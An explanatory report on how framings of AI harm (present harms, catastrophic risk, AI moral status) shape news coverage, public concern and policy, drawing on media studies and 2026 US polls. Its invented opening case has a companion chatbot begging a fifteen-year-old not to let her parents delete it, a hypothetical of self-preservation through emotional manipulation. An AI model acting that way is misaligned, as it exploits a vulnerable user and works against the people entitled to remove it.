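# Public attention to AI harms and its effect on policy

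## What is a framing of AI harm, and how is attention to it measured?

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often have different harms in mind. Many point to harms that AI is causing now or is about to cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs, injury to children and the local costs of data centers. Others fear that AI could cause mass death or human extinction, or that people could permanently lose control of it. A smaller group asks whether AI systems matter for their own sake, in which case people could wrong them. This report calls these three types of concern present harms, catastrophic risk and AI moral status.

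Framings of AI harm compete for news coverage and legislators' time, and the one with the best arguments may not win. Studying this competition requires a precise definition of a framing and a way to measure attention. Much of the research on both is American and predates today's AI, so applying it to current systems or other countries requires some care.

### One chatbot, three framings

The standard definition comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular reading of the subject. A framing can define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression"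 as the judgment, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not do all four, and many news stories only define the problem.

In an invented case, a fifteen-year-old named Nora spends four hours most nights talking to a companion chatbot, an AI program that plays the part of a friend. She sleeps badly and has stopped seeing her real friends. When she tells the chatbot that her parents want the app deleted, it replies with a plea to keep it.

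A reporter on children's health would probably use the present-harm framing and write about the girl's sleep and friendships. In this framing, the problem is a child's dependence on a product, and the cause is a company that tuned the product to keep users talking and let a minor sign up. The moral judgment is that the company exploited her. The remedies are age checks, time limits and a right for parents to sue, which are the usual ones for consumer products.

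Someone worried about catastrophic risk would focus on the begging and hardly mention the sleep. In this view, the problem is that a program resisted deletion by using a girl's affection, although nobody at the company asked for that. The cause is a way of training AI that produces behavior its makers did not choose and cannot reliably remove. One weak chatbot can do limited damage, but a far stronger system with the same habit could do a great deal, so building one is reckless. The remedy is to test powerful systems before release or to slow their development.

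Nobody in the story knows whether the chatbot's begging reflects something like feelings. If it does, the problem is that a company creates beings to please its customers and erases them on request, and the cause is that the company never checked whether they have feelings. That may wrong the chatbot as well as Nora. The remedy would be research into whether such systems have interests, and perhaps limits on how companies create and delete them.

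A remedy for one of these harms may do nothing about another, and some remedies conflict. An age check would help Nora but would not address a dangerous system that only adults use. Slowing the development of the most advanced AI would leave her app running, since a companion chatbot can work on a fairly weak model. Deleting the chatbot solves the problem in the present-harm version of the story but may be a wrong in the moral-status version. Legislators who had each heard only one version would draft different bills depending on which they had heard. This is why Entman held that what a framing omits can matter as much as what it includes.

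Wording alone can change what people choose. In an experiment that Entman cites, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a program with a certain result and a gamble. When people were told that the certain program would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they were told that 400 people would die under the same program, 22% did. The two descriptions of the program are arithmetically identical, but the three versions of Nora's story make different claims about what the begging shows, so someone who moves from one version to another may have changed their mind about the facts.

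Of the four jobs, AI framings may be weakest at diagnosing the cause. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and found that many struggled to say who is responsible for AI's effects on society. Some blamed developers, and some blamed governments and others who misuse the technology, but the most common answer was the data. The researchers found their interviewees through LinkedIn events, so the sample is not representative. Still, if people who work on the technology disagree about what to blame, outsiders have a lot of room to choose for themselves.

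Anthis and colleagues combined the interviews with an analysis of about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts on Twitter. Two of the disputes they describe affect how readers respond to Nora's story: whether an AI system is a tool or a "digital mind", and whether to slow or speed up AI development. Readers who see the chatbot as a tool will find the moral-status version absurd, and those who want faster progress will object to the remedy for catastrophic risk even if the chatbot's begging frightens them.

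### Does the news set people's priorities?

People have to notice an issue before they can argue over how to frame it. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The media agenda is the ranking of issues by how much coverage they get, and the public agenda is the ranking by how important people say they are. The policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are working on, which researchers can trace through hearings, bills and speeches.

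The three don't always occur together. Nora's story could lead the news for a week without prompting a hearing, and a committee could spend months on a technical AI bill that few voters have heard of. Public attention can help put an issue on the policy agenda, but timing and having a proposal ready also matter.

Research on the link between the media and public agendas began with Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, whom they expected to be the most open to campaign news. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much coverage each campaign issue received in the newspapers, news magazines and television newscasts that reached the town. The correlation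 between the voters' ranking of issues and the media's was about +0.97 for prominent stories and +0.98 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match.

Those figures are very high, partly because the comparison covered only a handful of issues and pooled all the voters together. It therefore could not show that any individual voter's priorities came from the news she had seen. Later results are lower. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 further studies around the world and puts most of their correlations at +0.50 or better. The results vary widely, with a correlation of +0.90 for the leading daily paper in Pamplona, Spain, and +0.39 for a mayoral election in Machida City, Japan.

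McCombs and Shaw measured coverage and opinion in one town over nearly the same weeks, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown that coverage shaped opinion. Editors want readers, so they may cover what people already worry about. Events may also drive both coverage and opinion. In 1968, the war in Vietnam and unrest at home occupied journalists and voters alike.

Experiments can test whether news coverage changes which problems people consider important. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch evening news recordings over several days, without telling them that the recordings had been edited. In the first experiment, one group saw four extra stories, eighteen minutes in all, about weaknesses in American defense, and the other group saw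 no defense stories. The group that saw the extra stories ranked defense sixth of eight national problems beforehand and second afterwards, while the other group's ranking of defense stayed about the same. In the second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw pollution stories, and defense rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw defense stories.

Extra stories about inflation had no effect. Iyengar and colleagues attributed this to viewers already rating inflation's importance at 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for an increase. Each group had only thirteen to fifteen people, and they completed the final questionnaire just a day after the last newscast. The experiments establish that coverage can raise an issue's importance to viewers, which the Chapel Hill study could not. They do not show how much of the Chapel Hill correlation was due to this effect,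 or how long the effect lasts.

Coverage also doesn't always change how the public judges an issue. McCombs gives the example of President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which American news outlets covered relentlessly while most of the public declined to judge Clinton's presidency by it. He argues that the news influences people most when a topic seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. The correlation between voters' priorities and those of television news was +0.05 among voters who saw little relevance in the topic, and +0.55 among those who found it relevant and also felt unsure about it. If that holds for AI, people who think catastrophic risk has nothing to do with their lives may ignore coverage of it, even though uncertainty is high because hardly anyone can check the risk against their own experience.

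### Worry, priority and support

Public "attention" to an AI harm can mean several things, and polls often fail to distinguish them. *Concern* is how worried people say they are about an issue in a survey. *Salience* is how important they consider it compared with other issues. (Entman uses "salient" differently, to mean that a piece of information is easy to notice and remember.) *Policy support* is whether they favor a particular measure, such as a ban on companion chatbots for minors. A person can support that ban but feel only mildly worried and rank the subject fifteenth in importance.

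Each of these needs its own measure, and so does the media agenda. For news coverage, researchers count articles, which takes judgment. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) started with links to 1.2 million English-language articles about AI. After filtering out unsuitable outlets and losing many more articles to paywalls and dead links, the researchers had the text of 42,853. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, identified negative effects of AI in 16,312 of them. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 effects into categories and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o did much worse at the same task and put about 15% of the sample into plainly wrong categories. The researchers therefore reported only the six broad categories in which GPT-4o had caught at least 70% of the cases the human coders found.

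The choice of categories also determines which framings can be counted. Allaham and colleagues separate existential risks, such as loss of control over AI, from cognitive risks, which include over-reliance and emotional harm. Nora's story could fall into either category, depending on who wrote it. But the researchers define an impact as an effect on individuals, organizations, communities or society, so their count would probably exclude an article about a wrong done to the chatbot.

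Search volume is quicker to obtain. Google Trends, a free service, shows how often people search for a term relative to that term's peak in the chosen place and period. It is good for finding the week when interest jumped but poor at explaining why, since a frightened parent and a student writing an essay can type the same words.

Pollsters mostly measure concern and policy support with closed questions, which name the issue and offer a set of answers. These are easy to compare over time, but they prompt people to think about the issue, and respondents can easily say they are "very worried" about each of ten issues in a row. Framing also affects answers to policy questions. Entman cites research on AIDS testing in which a majority backed patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A pollster who asks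 about AI rules "to protect children" should expect a different majority from one who asks about rules "that could slow innovation".

Salience is the hardest to measure. According to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, time and attention are limited, so an issue can only be important relative to others. Pollsters usually ask people to say in their own words what the most important problem facing the country is today, a question George Gallup developed in the 1930s. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* draws on 10,492 people who have answered a question of this kind since 2023. Anyone who mentions AI unprompted presumably cares about it. But each person usually gives only one answer, which leaves out almost every issue.

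A deeper problem, set out by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003) in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, is that the answers combine how much people care about an issue with how far policy is from what they want. Suppose a voter wants policy at point S on some issue and actual policy is at point Q. The distance |S − Q| is how much of a problem the issue is for her. A separate weight, b, is how much she cares about it, and her weights across all issues add up to 1. The product b × |S − Q| measures how important a problem the issue is, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product. AI could therefore drop out of the answers because people care less about it, because AI policy has improved, or because another problem, such as rising prices, took first place.

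Wlezien found this pattern in Gallup's American polls. Between 1973 and 2000, more people named the economy as the most important problem when economic indicators worsened, and more named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia grew. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" produced very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

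Other changes of wording matter a great deal and bear directly on catastrophic risk. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave about 900 American adults one of four versions of the question in September 2009, during a severe economic slump.

| What the question asked for | Named the economy or unemployment | Named global warming or the environment |
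|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

Human extinction caused by AI would also be a future problem for the whole world, so the traditional question will tend to miss people who fear it. The last version is imperfect too, because it records only what people think would be worst. Someone can expect the worst from global warming and still want the government to deal with jobs first.

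The same algebra shows how a person can be very worried about AI without that worry deciding their vote. In the voting models that Wlezien builds on, a voter adds up b × |S − Q| over all the issues and prefers the candidate with the smaller total, where Q is now the candidate's position. A neighbor of Nora's might be badly frightened by AI but give it a weight of only 0.05, against 0.60 for the cost of living. Candidate A is 9 points away from her on AI and candidate B is 1 point away, which favors B by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. On the cost of living, A is 2 points away and B is 4, which favors A by 0.60 × 2 = 1.2. If the candidates are tied on all other issues, she votes for A even though A's AI policy scares her.

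Giving AI more weight might not change a voter's choice either. If both candidates are equally far from her on AI, the issue adds the same amount to each candidate's total and doesn't affect her choice, however much she cares about it. This is plausible for a new issue on which the parties have not taken sides. The weights people report may also differ from the ones they use when voting. Tests of whether voters rely more on the issues they call personally important have given mixed results.

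News coverage can change these weights, though. Iyengar and colleagues found that viewers of the altered newscasts also gave the problems they had seen more weight when judging the president's overall performance, an effect called priming. A campaign season full of stories like Nora's might raise her neighbor's weight of 0.05 enough to change a vote, if the candidates disagreed about AI and the coverage lasted until election day.

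## Which AI harms do the news media cover?

Stories like Nora's were uncommon in the news before 2025. Journalists who reported on AI's harms wrote mostly about jobs, political fakery, privacy and bias. They wrote less about people relying too heavily on chatbots, and even less about human extinction. This ranking comes from researchers who sorted thousands of articles by the harms they describe. Most of their samples end in 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is much less certain after two more years of AI news.

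### Before ChatGPT

The longest record is Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz's 2017 analysis of keywords and tone in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, they found that largely optimistic coverage gave way to more critical reporting with more interest in ethics. Anthis and colleagues describe the same results as growing worry about losing control of AI and growing hope for uses such as health care. Both descriptions can be true, since a newspaper can print more criticism and more hopeful stories over the same period. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) list this analysis among the many older ones that found mostly positive coverage, so the overall tone seems to have stayed favorable.

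British news coverage of AI in 2018 was largely about products, according to a study led by J. Scott Brennen for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, the institute's director at the time, reports that nearly 60% of the articles centered on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada similarly found that outlets treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics.

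For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students hand-code 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that had AI as a central topic. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of them, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%.

That favorable balance came from one newspaper, the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Of its articles, 58% stressed benefits. The other two papers together ran 50 articles stressing costs and 37 stressing benefits. So whether "the American press" appears to have been for or against AI in 2022 depends heavily on how many business stories the sample includes.

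The most common complaint, raised in 53% of these articles, was that AI didn't work very well. About a quarter raised power and regulation, a similar share raised bias and inequality, and a fifth raised surveillance or privacy. Only five articles mentioned mass job loss, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. When journalists used a word like "superintelligence" at all, they were usually criticizing it as hype.

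### Which harms ranked highest from 2022 to 2024?

The two broadest comparisons come from Allaham and colleagues, whose trouble sorting articles by computer was described earlier. They covered 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024 and ranked six kinds of harm by the share of harm-reporting articles that mentioned each. An article could count toward more than one kind.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles reporting any AI harm |
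|---|---|
| Societal (jobs and the economy, political deception, damage to journalism) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, emotional harm, loss of human creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive, sexual or violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Economic harm alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, and deception or manipulation in 18.5%. Societal harms received the most coverage in every region, followed by legal harms. Existential risk was covered most in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% of harm-reporting articles in each, and least in Africa.

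GPT-4o's sorting errors make the order lower down the table less certain. Content safety and existential risk are only about one percentage point apart, which is too small a difference to trust. The gap between existential risk and societal harm is too large for any plausible number of sorting errors to close.

In a companion study of six countries, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a different set of categories, from a catalog of AI risks that researchers at MIT maintain. GPT-4o handled these far better. It scored 0.90 against human coders on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study. The sample was 12,385 harm-reporting articles, nearly two-thirds of them American, and these are the shares for the four categories with full figures:

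| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

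Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and fraud, received the most coverage in four of the six countries. American and South African outlets covered economic and social harm most. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East might explain the interest in discrimination in South Africa and Israel, but they did not test this.

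Harm from people's interaction with AI, which would include Nora's dependence on her chatbot, was the least covered category, at 9.3% of articles overall. In this scheme, extinction shares a category with ordinary malfunctions, so the 20% of American articles about "AI system safety, failures, & limitations" covers both human extinction and chatbot errors. Neither study gives a separate figure for stories about wrongs done to AI systems.

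The two studies broadly agree, but they aren't independent, because both draw English-language articles from the same news database over the same months. Both largely miss articles behind paywalls, so they describe the free English-language web better than subscription newspapers. They also miss countries where journalists have less freedom to write about danger. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found pervasive national pride and almost no mention of risk.

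Left-wing and right-wing outlets in the US reported on different harms, sometimes under the same label. In the six-country study, right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their harm-reporting articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets. But writers on the right meant chatbots that favored liberals, or Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of color, while writers on the left meant mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, or a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Both groups of readers might therefore support a politician who promised to end AI bias, but disagree about what counts as bias.

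Coverage of extinction also had a partisan slant, with right-wing outlets giving it more attention. When covering system safety, right-wing outlets focused on AI that could cause mass harm or escape human control, while left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that were easy to break. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of harm-reporting articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% of those from left-wing outlets. Right-wing outlets published only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles in the six-country study, so a few prolific websites could have produced much of its American pattern.

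### From ChatGPT to the end of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, at a fairly quiet time for AI news. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues followed, the number of articles about AI had peaked in 2019 and then fallen. It rose sharply in 2023.

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and Google searches for AI rose at the same time. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles dated from before the launch. The true increase could be somewhat smaller, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages.

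The share of articles with words suggesting danger, such as "risk", "threat" or "warn", also rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 of the sentences that used such words, half from before the launch and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were similar. Much of the new worry concerned fraud, abuse and cheating on school exams. Reports that talking to chatbots could hurt people's mental health had also begun to appear.

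Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 brought catastrophic risk into the news. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful language models. AI researchers and company heads signed it. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting articles the next day, so their figures include coverage of the letter but almost no coverage of the statement.

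Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) sorted 74 opinion pieces about AI, published in Swedish newspapers by October 2023, by whether the central argument concerned a concrete (near-term) risk, a hypothetical or existential (long-term) risk, or no risk. They found 31 pieces about near-term risk and 11 about long-term risk. Both kinds became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but the near-term pieces increased much more. In their paper, *Setting the AI Agenda*, they write that much media attention turned to extinction after the pause letter, but their Swedish data show a milder shift.

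The only series that runs past 2024 comes from a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing both an AI term and a risk term. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, growing fastest after 2022. Some of that rise is probably due to ordinary business reporting mentioning AI more often. For example, an article about a bank could be counted if it mentioned the bank's new chatbot in one paragraph and a risk in another.

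Shen also used software to find recurring topics in these articles and matched the topics to the MIT catalog. Four of the catalog's seven categories appeared strongly enough to track: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and economic and environmental harm. The categories that would include chatbot dependence and loss of control were not among them. The labels can be misleading, though, because the peaks in "misinformation" were mostly news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act.

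During 2025, attention moved toward chatbots, children and jobs, though no count of articles shows how large this shift was. Anthis and colleagues point to the spread of the phrase "AI psychosis", which journalists and the public adopted for mental health crises linked to heavy chatbot use, despite objections from some health professionals. The media had already been covering jobs. Economic harm appeared in about 10% of AI articles in the 27-country sample, which ended in October 2024. Vicsek and colleagues found mass job loss, a narrower category, in a much smaller share of articles, five out of 208 (about 2%).

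Coverage of AI's dangers surged again in the autumn of 2026. Shen's series ends in December 2025 and the others end earlier, so they can't show how big this surge was or which harms it covered. Impressions formed during a surge can be misleading. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the number of AI articles grew more than sixfold, while the share with any language of danger rose by seven percentage points. Readers probably noticed the growth in AI coverage far more than the rise in that share.

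### Who supplies the framings?

Reporters get much of their framing of AI from the people they quote, and before ChatGPT those people most often worked for companies. Vicsek and colleagues found someone from a company or business in 155 of the 208 articles they studied, and an expert, programmer or researcher from outside the companies in 134. Politicians and officials appeared in 35, former company employees in 32, and activists in eight.

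The tone of articles varied with the sources they quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% stressed its benefits, compared with 12% of those in which nobody quoted had a stake. University researchers often had a stake, since many were describing systems they had built. Seven of the eight articles quoting activists stressed drawbacks, as did 63% of those quoting politicians or officials.

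This doesn't prove that sources determine the framing. A reporter who already plans a critical story will look for a critic, and some reporters supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the *New York Times* still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*.

After ChatGPT's release, the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected contained relatively more quotations and more references to executives, lawmakers and national leaders. The pause letter introduced an unusual kind of news source, the AI insider who warns about AI. Executives had mostly appeared in the news to promote products, but some were now also helping to frame AI as a potential catastrophe. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until a dispute with the company, and her co-authors responded to the letter by calling for a focus on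 harms already happening.

In the Swedish debate, academics wrote 31 of the 74 opinion pieces, industry 15, politicians 14 and nonprofits 10. Bruinsma and colleagues found that no politician or nonprofit wrote a piece centered on long-term risk. Academics wrote eight of the eleven such pieces. They included economists, philosophers and neuroscientists, but no computer scientists, who wrote mainly about near-term problems. One mathematician wrote four of the pieces, so in a debate this small, one person can account for much of the attention a framing gets in the national press.

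Framings also change as other people reuse them. Anthis and colleagues think of the topics in AI news and tweets as building blocks that people combine to suit their interests. An entrepreneur can combine talk of computer chips with talk of a new industrial revolution, while a critic can link chips to fear of uncontrolled AI or to the environmental harm of running them.

A message usually loses its qualifications as it spreads, and this can reverse its effect. If someone argues that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate AI strictly, investors may act on only the first claim and put money into building it. The best-known case involves Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and loudest advocates of slowing AI down to prevent human extinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky played a critical part in the decision to start the company.

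Some framings are also easier to shift than others. People have seen machines as humanlike for decades, partly because of films such as *The Terminator*, and Anthis and colleagues doubt that anyone can change this. But people have not settled on what kind of humanlike thing an AI system is. Interviewees called it an assistant, an invisible friend and a "proto-entity", and the researchers expect more competition between framings when opinion is this unsettled. These are interpretations of interviews and texts, and the researchers did not measure whether any framing changed what people did.

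### Does the press favor doom?

Many people in the technology industry believe that news coverage of AI focuses on the risk of extinction. Nielsen reports that computer scientists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and too focused on "killer robots". The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which journalists play up extinction and draw attention away from current problems. The number of stories about extinction doesn't by itself show whether they displace other stories.

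Only about 2.8% of the 42,853 articles about AI in the 27-country sample raised existential risk. These roughly 1,180 articles made up 7.24% of the 16,312 that reported harms, and averaged more than one a day for almost three years.

Raw counts are even more misleading over time. Suppose extinction came up in 5% of AI articles before ChatGPT and 2.5% afterwards (both percentages are invented). Ryazanov and colleagues found an average of 132 AI articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 afterwards, so the number of extinction stories would rise from about 7 a month to 21. The count would triple even though extinction's share of AI news had halved. Raw counts are still useful for judging how often readers come across the idea, but they can't show that editors prefer it to other AI stories.

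So the evidence up to late 2024 is against the critics' narrow claim about extinction. The topic may get more coverage in opinion pages than in news pages, since 15% of the Swedish opinion pieces were about long-term risk. These studies also weigh every article equally, but one front-page warning from a famous scientist could reach more people than fifty short items about privacy.

A broader version of the complaint is that journalists are too negative about AI in general. To test this, Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 that matched the same search but were not really about AI. The AI articles came from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models classified each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed.

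North American outlets were the most negative about AI. The models rated 33.1% of their AI articles as negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere, and the lessons in their AI coverage tended to concern skepticism, risk and greed. But 40.8% of the North American comparison articles were also negative, and in all four regions AI articles were less negative than comparison articles. North American AI articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, though this gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. American and Canadian journalists seem to be negative about most subjects. However, the comparison articles were not a sample of all news, because each had to contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence", even if "AI" referred to Air India.

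The critics have a better case when they say that coverage is vague. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read sentences with danger language. The share describing only a broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled after ChatGPT's release, from 13% to 28% by one person's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Someone who hears that experts are worried about "the dangers of AI" could think this means stolen passwords or the end of the world.

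## Which AI harms do people fear, and which affect their votes?

In September 2026, 73% of American adults told one pollster that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. But in Gallup's polls from January to July of that year, no more than 1% of Americans in any month named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem. Quoting only one of these figures can make the public look terrified or indifferent, because people can be concerned about an issue without ranking it above other problems (its salience). Americans also fear hacking and lost jobs much more than extinction.

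### How worried are Americans about AI?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on whether the survey offered a middle answer. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in October and found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Pew Research Center polled 3,488 adults in June and offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

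The two polls aren't exactly comparable, because being excited about AI is not quite the same as thinking it good for society. Still, the middle answer seems to attract far more optimists than pessimists. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer, and again only 9% chose the positive one, while nearly four in ten chose the negative one, according to Semafor. Many people who call AI good when they have to choose probably don't feel strongly about it. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

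Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Of those surveyed, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers a February survey in which 63% said "too quickly", 19% chose the right pace and 2% said "too slowly". That survey also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. The view that AI is moving too fast looks fairly firm, since the two surveys found nearly the same share holding it despite being seven months apart and offering different answers.

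### How many Americans expect extinction?

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on the question. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which pollsters asked 1,202 adults in late September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Other pollsters asked how likely extinction was. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a September poll of over 2,000 adults for *Politico*. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives further results from the Ipsos poll in October. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, from late May and early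 June.

| What the poll asked about | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival (September) | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival (September) | Very concerned | 38% |
| Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (September) | Moderate or higher | About two-thirds |
| Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (September) | Almost certain | 17% |
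| Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI (October) | High | 33% |
| Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI (May–June) | Likely | 27% |

Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent can be very concerned about a child's operation while believing the surgeon who says that 99 in 100 go well. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible can also answer yes to a question worded "could potentially". Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if any risk counts, but only about a third or fewer call the risk high or extinction likely.

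In September, the heads of several AI companies publicly backed a slowdown, which may have raised the figures from the *Politico* and Quinnipiac polls. The results from *The Argument* and ABC, one from before September and one from after, are only six points apart, but their wording differs, so the gap can't show how much the warnings changed people's minds. Quinnipiac asked a broader question in both March and September, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%.

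The finding that 17% are "almost certain" calls for some caution. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because these can badly mismeasure extreme opinions. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. When a survey finds a small group with a startling belief, that result needs checking against a second survey before anyone relies on it.

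### Which harms do Americans fear most?

ABC asked the same people about several harms, so its poll allows the cleanest ranking. It found that 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Fewer saw a high risk that people would become unable to decide things for themselves without AI (62%), that economic inequality would grow (54%), or that humanity would go extinct (33%).

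The hacking question doesn't distinguish between criminals using AI and AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. But most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

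Loss of control ranks higher when people are asked what the government should do. In the September AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could rate every goal highly, so the tie doesn't show which of the two they would choose over the other. Taken together, the polls put job losses and misuse by people near the top, loss of control below misuse, and extinction at the bottom.

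ABC's list did not include privacy, which might have come near the top if it had. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy, more than the 56% who said it hurts job creation.

This order is close to the one in news coverage up to late 2024, which also put economic harm and malicious use far ahead of extinction. The main exception is over-reliance. Journalists wrote little about harms like Nora's dependence on her chatbot, but Americans are now almost as likely to see a high risk of people being unable to make decisions without AI as a high risk to jobs. Among those under 50, 67% see a high risk of such over-reliance. The coverage figures are two years older than the poll, and reporting on chatbots and children grew in between. People may also have noticed over-reliance in themselves or their children.

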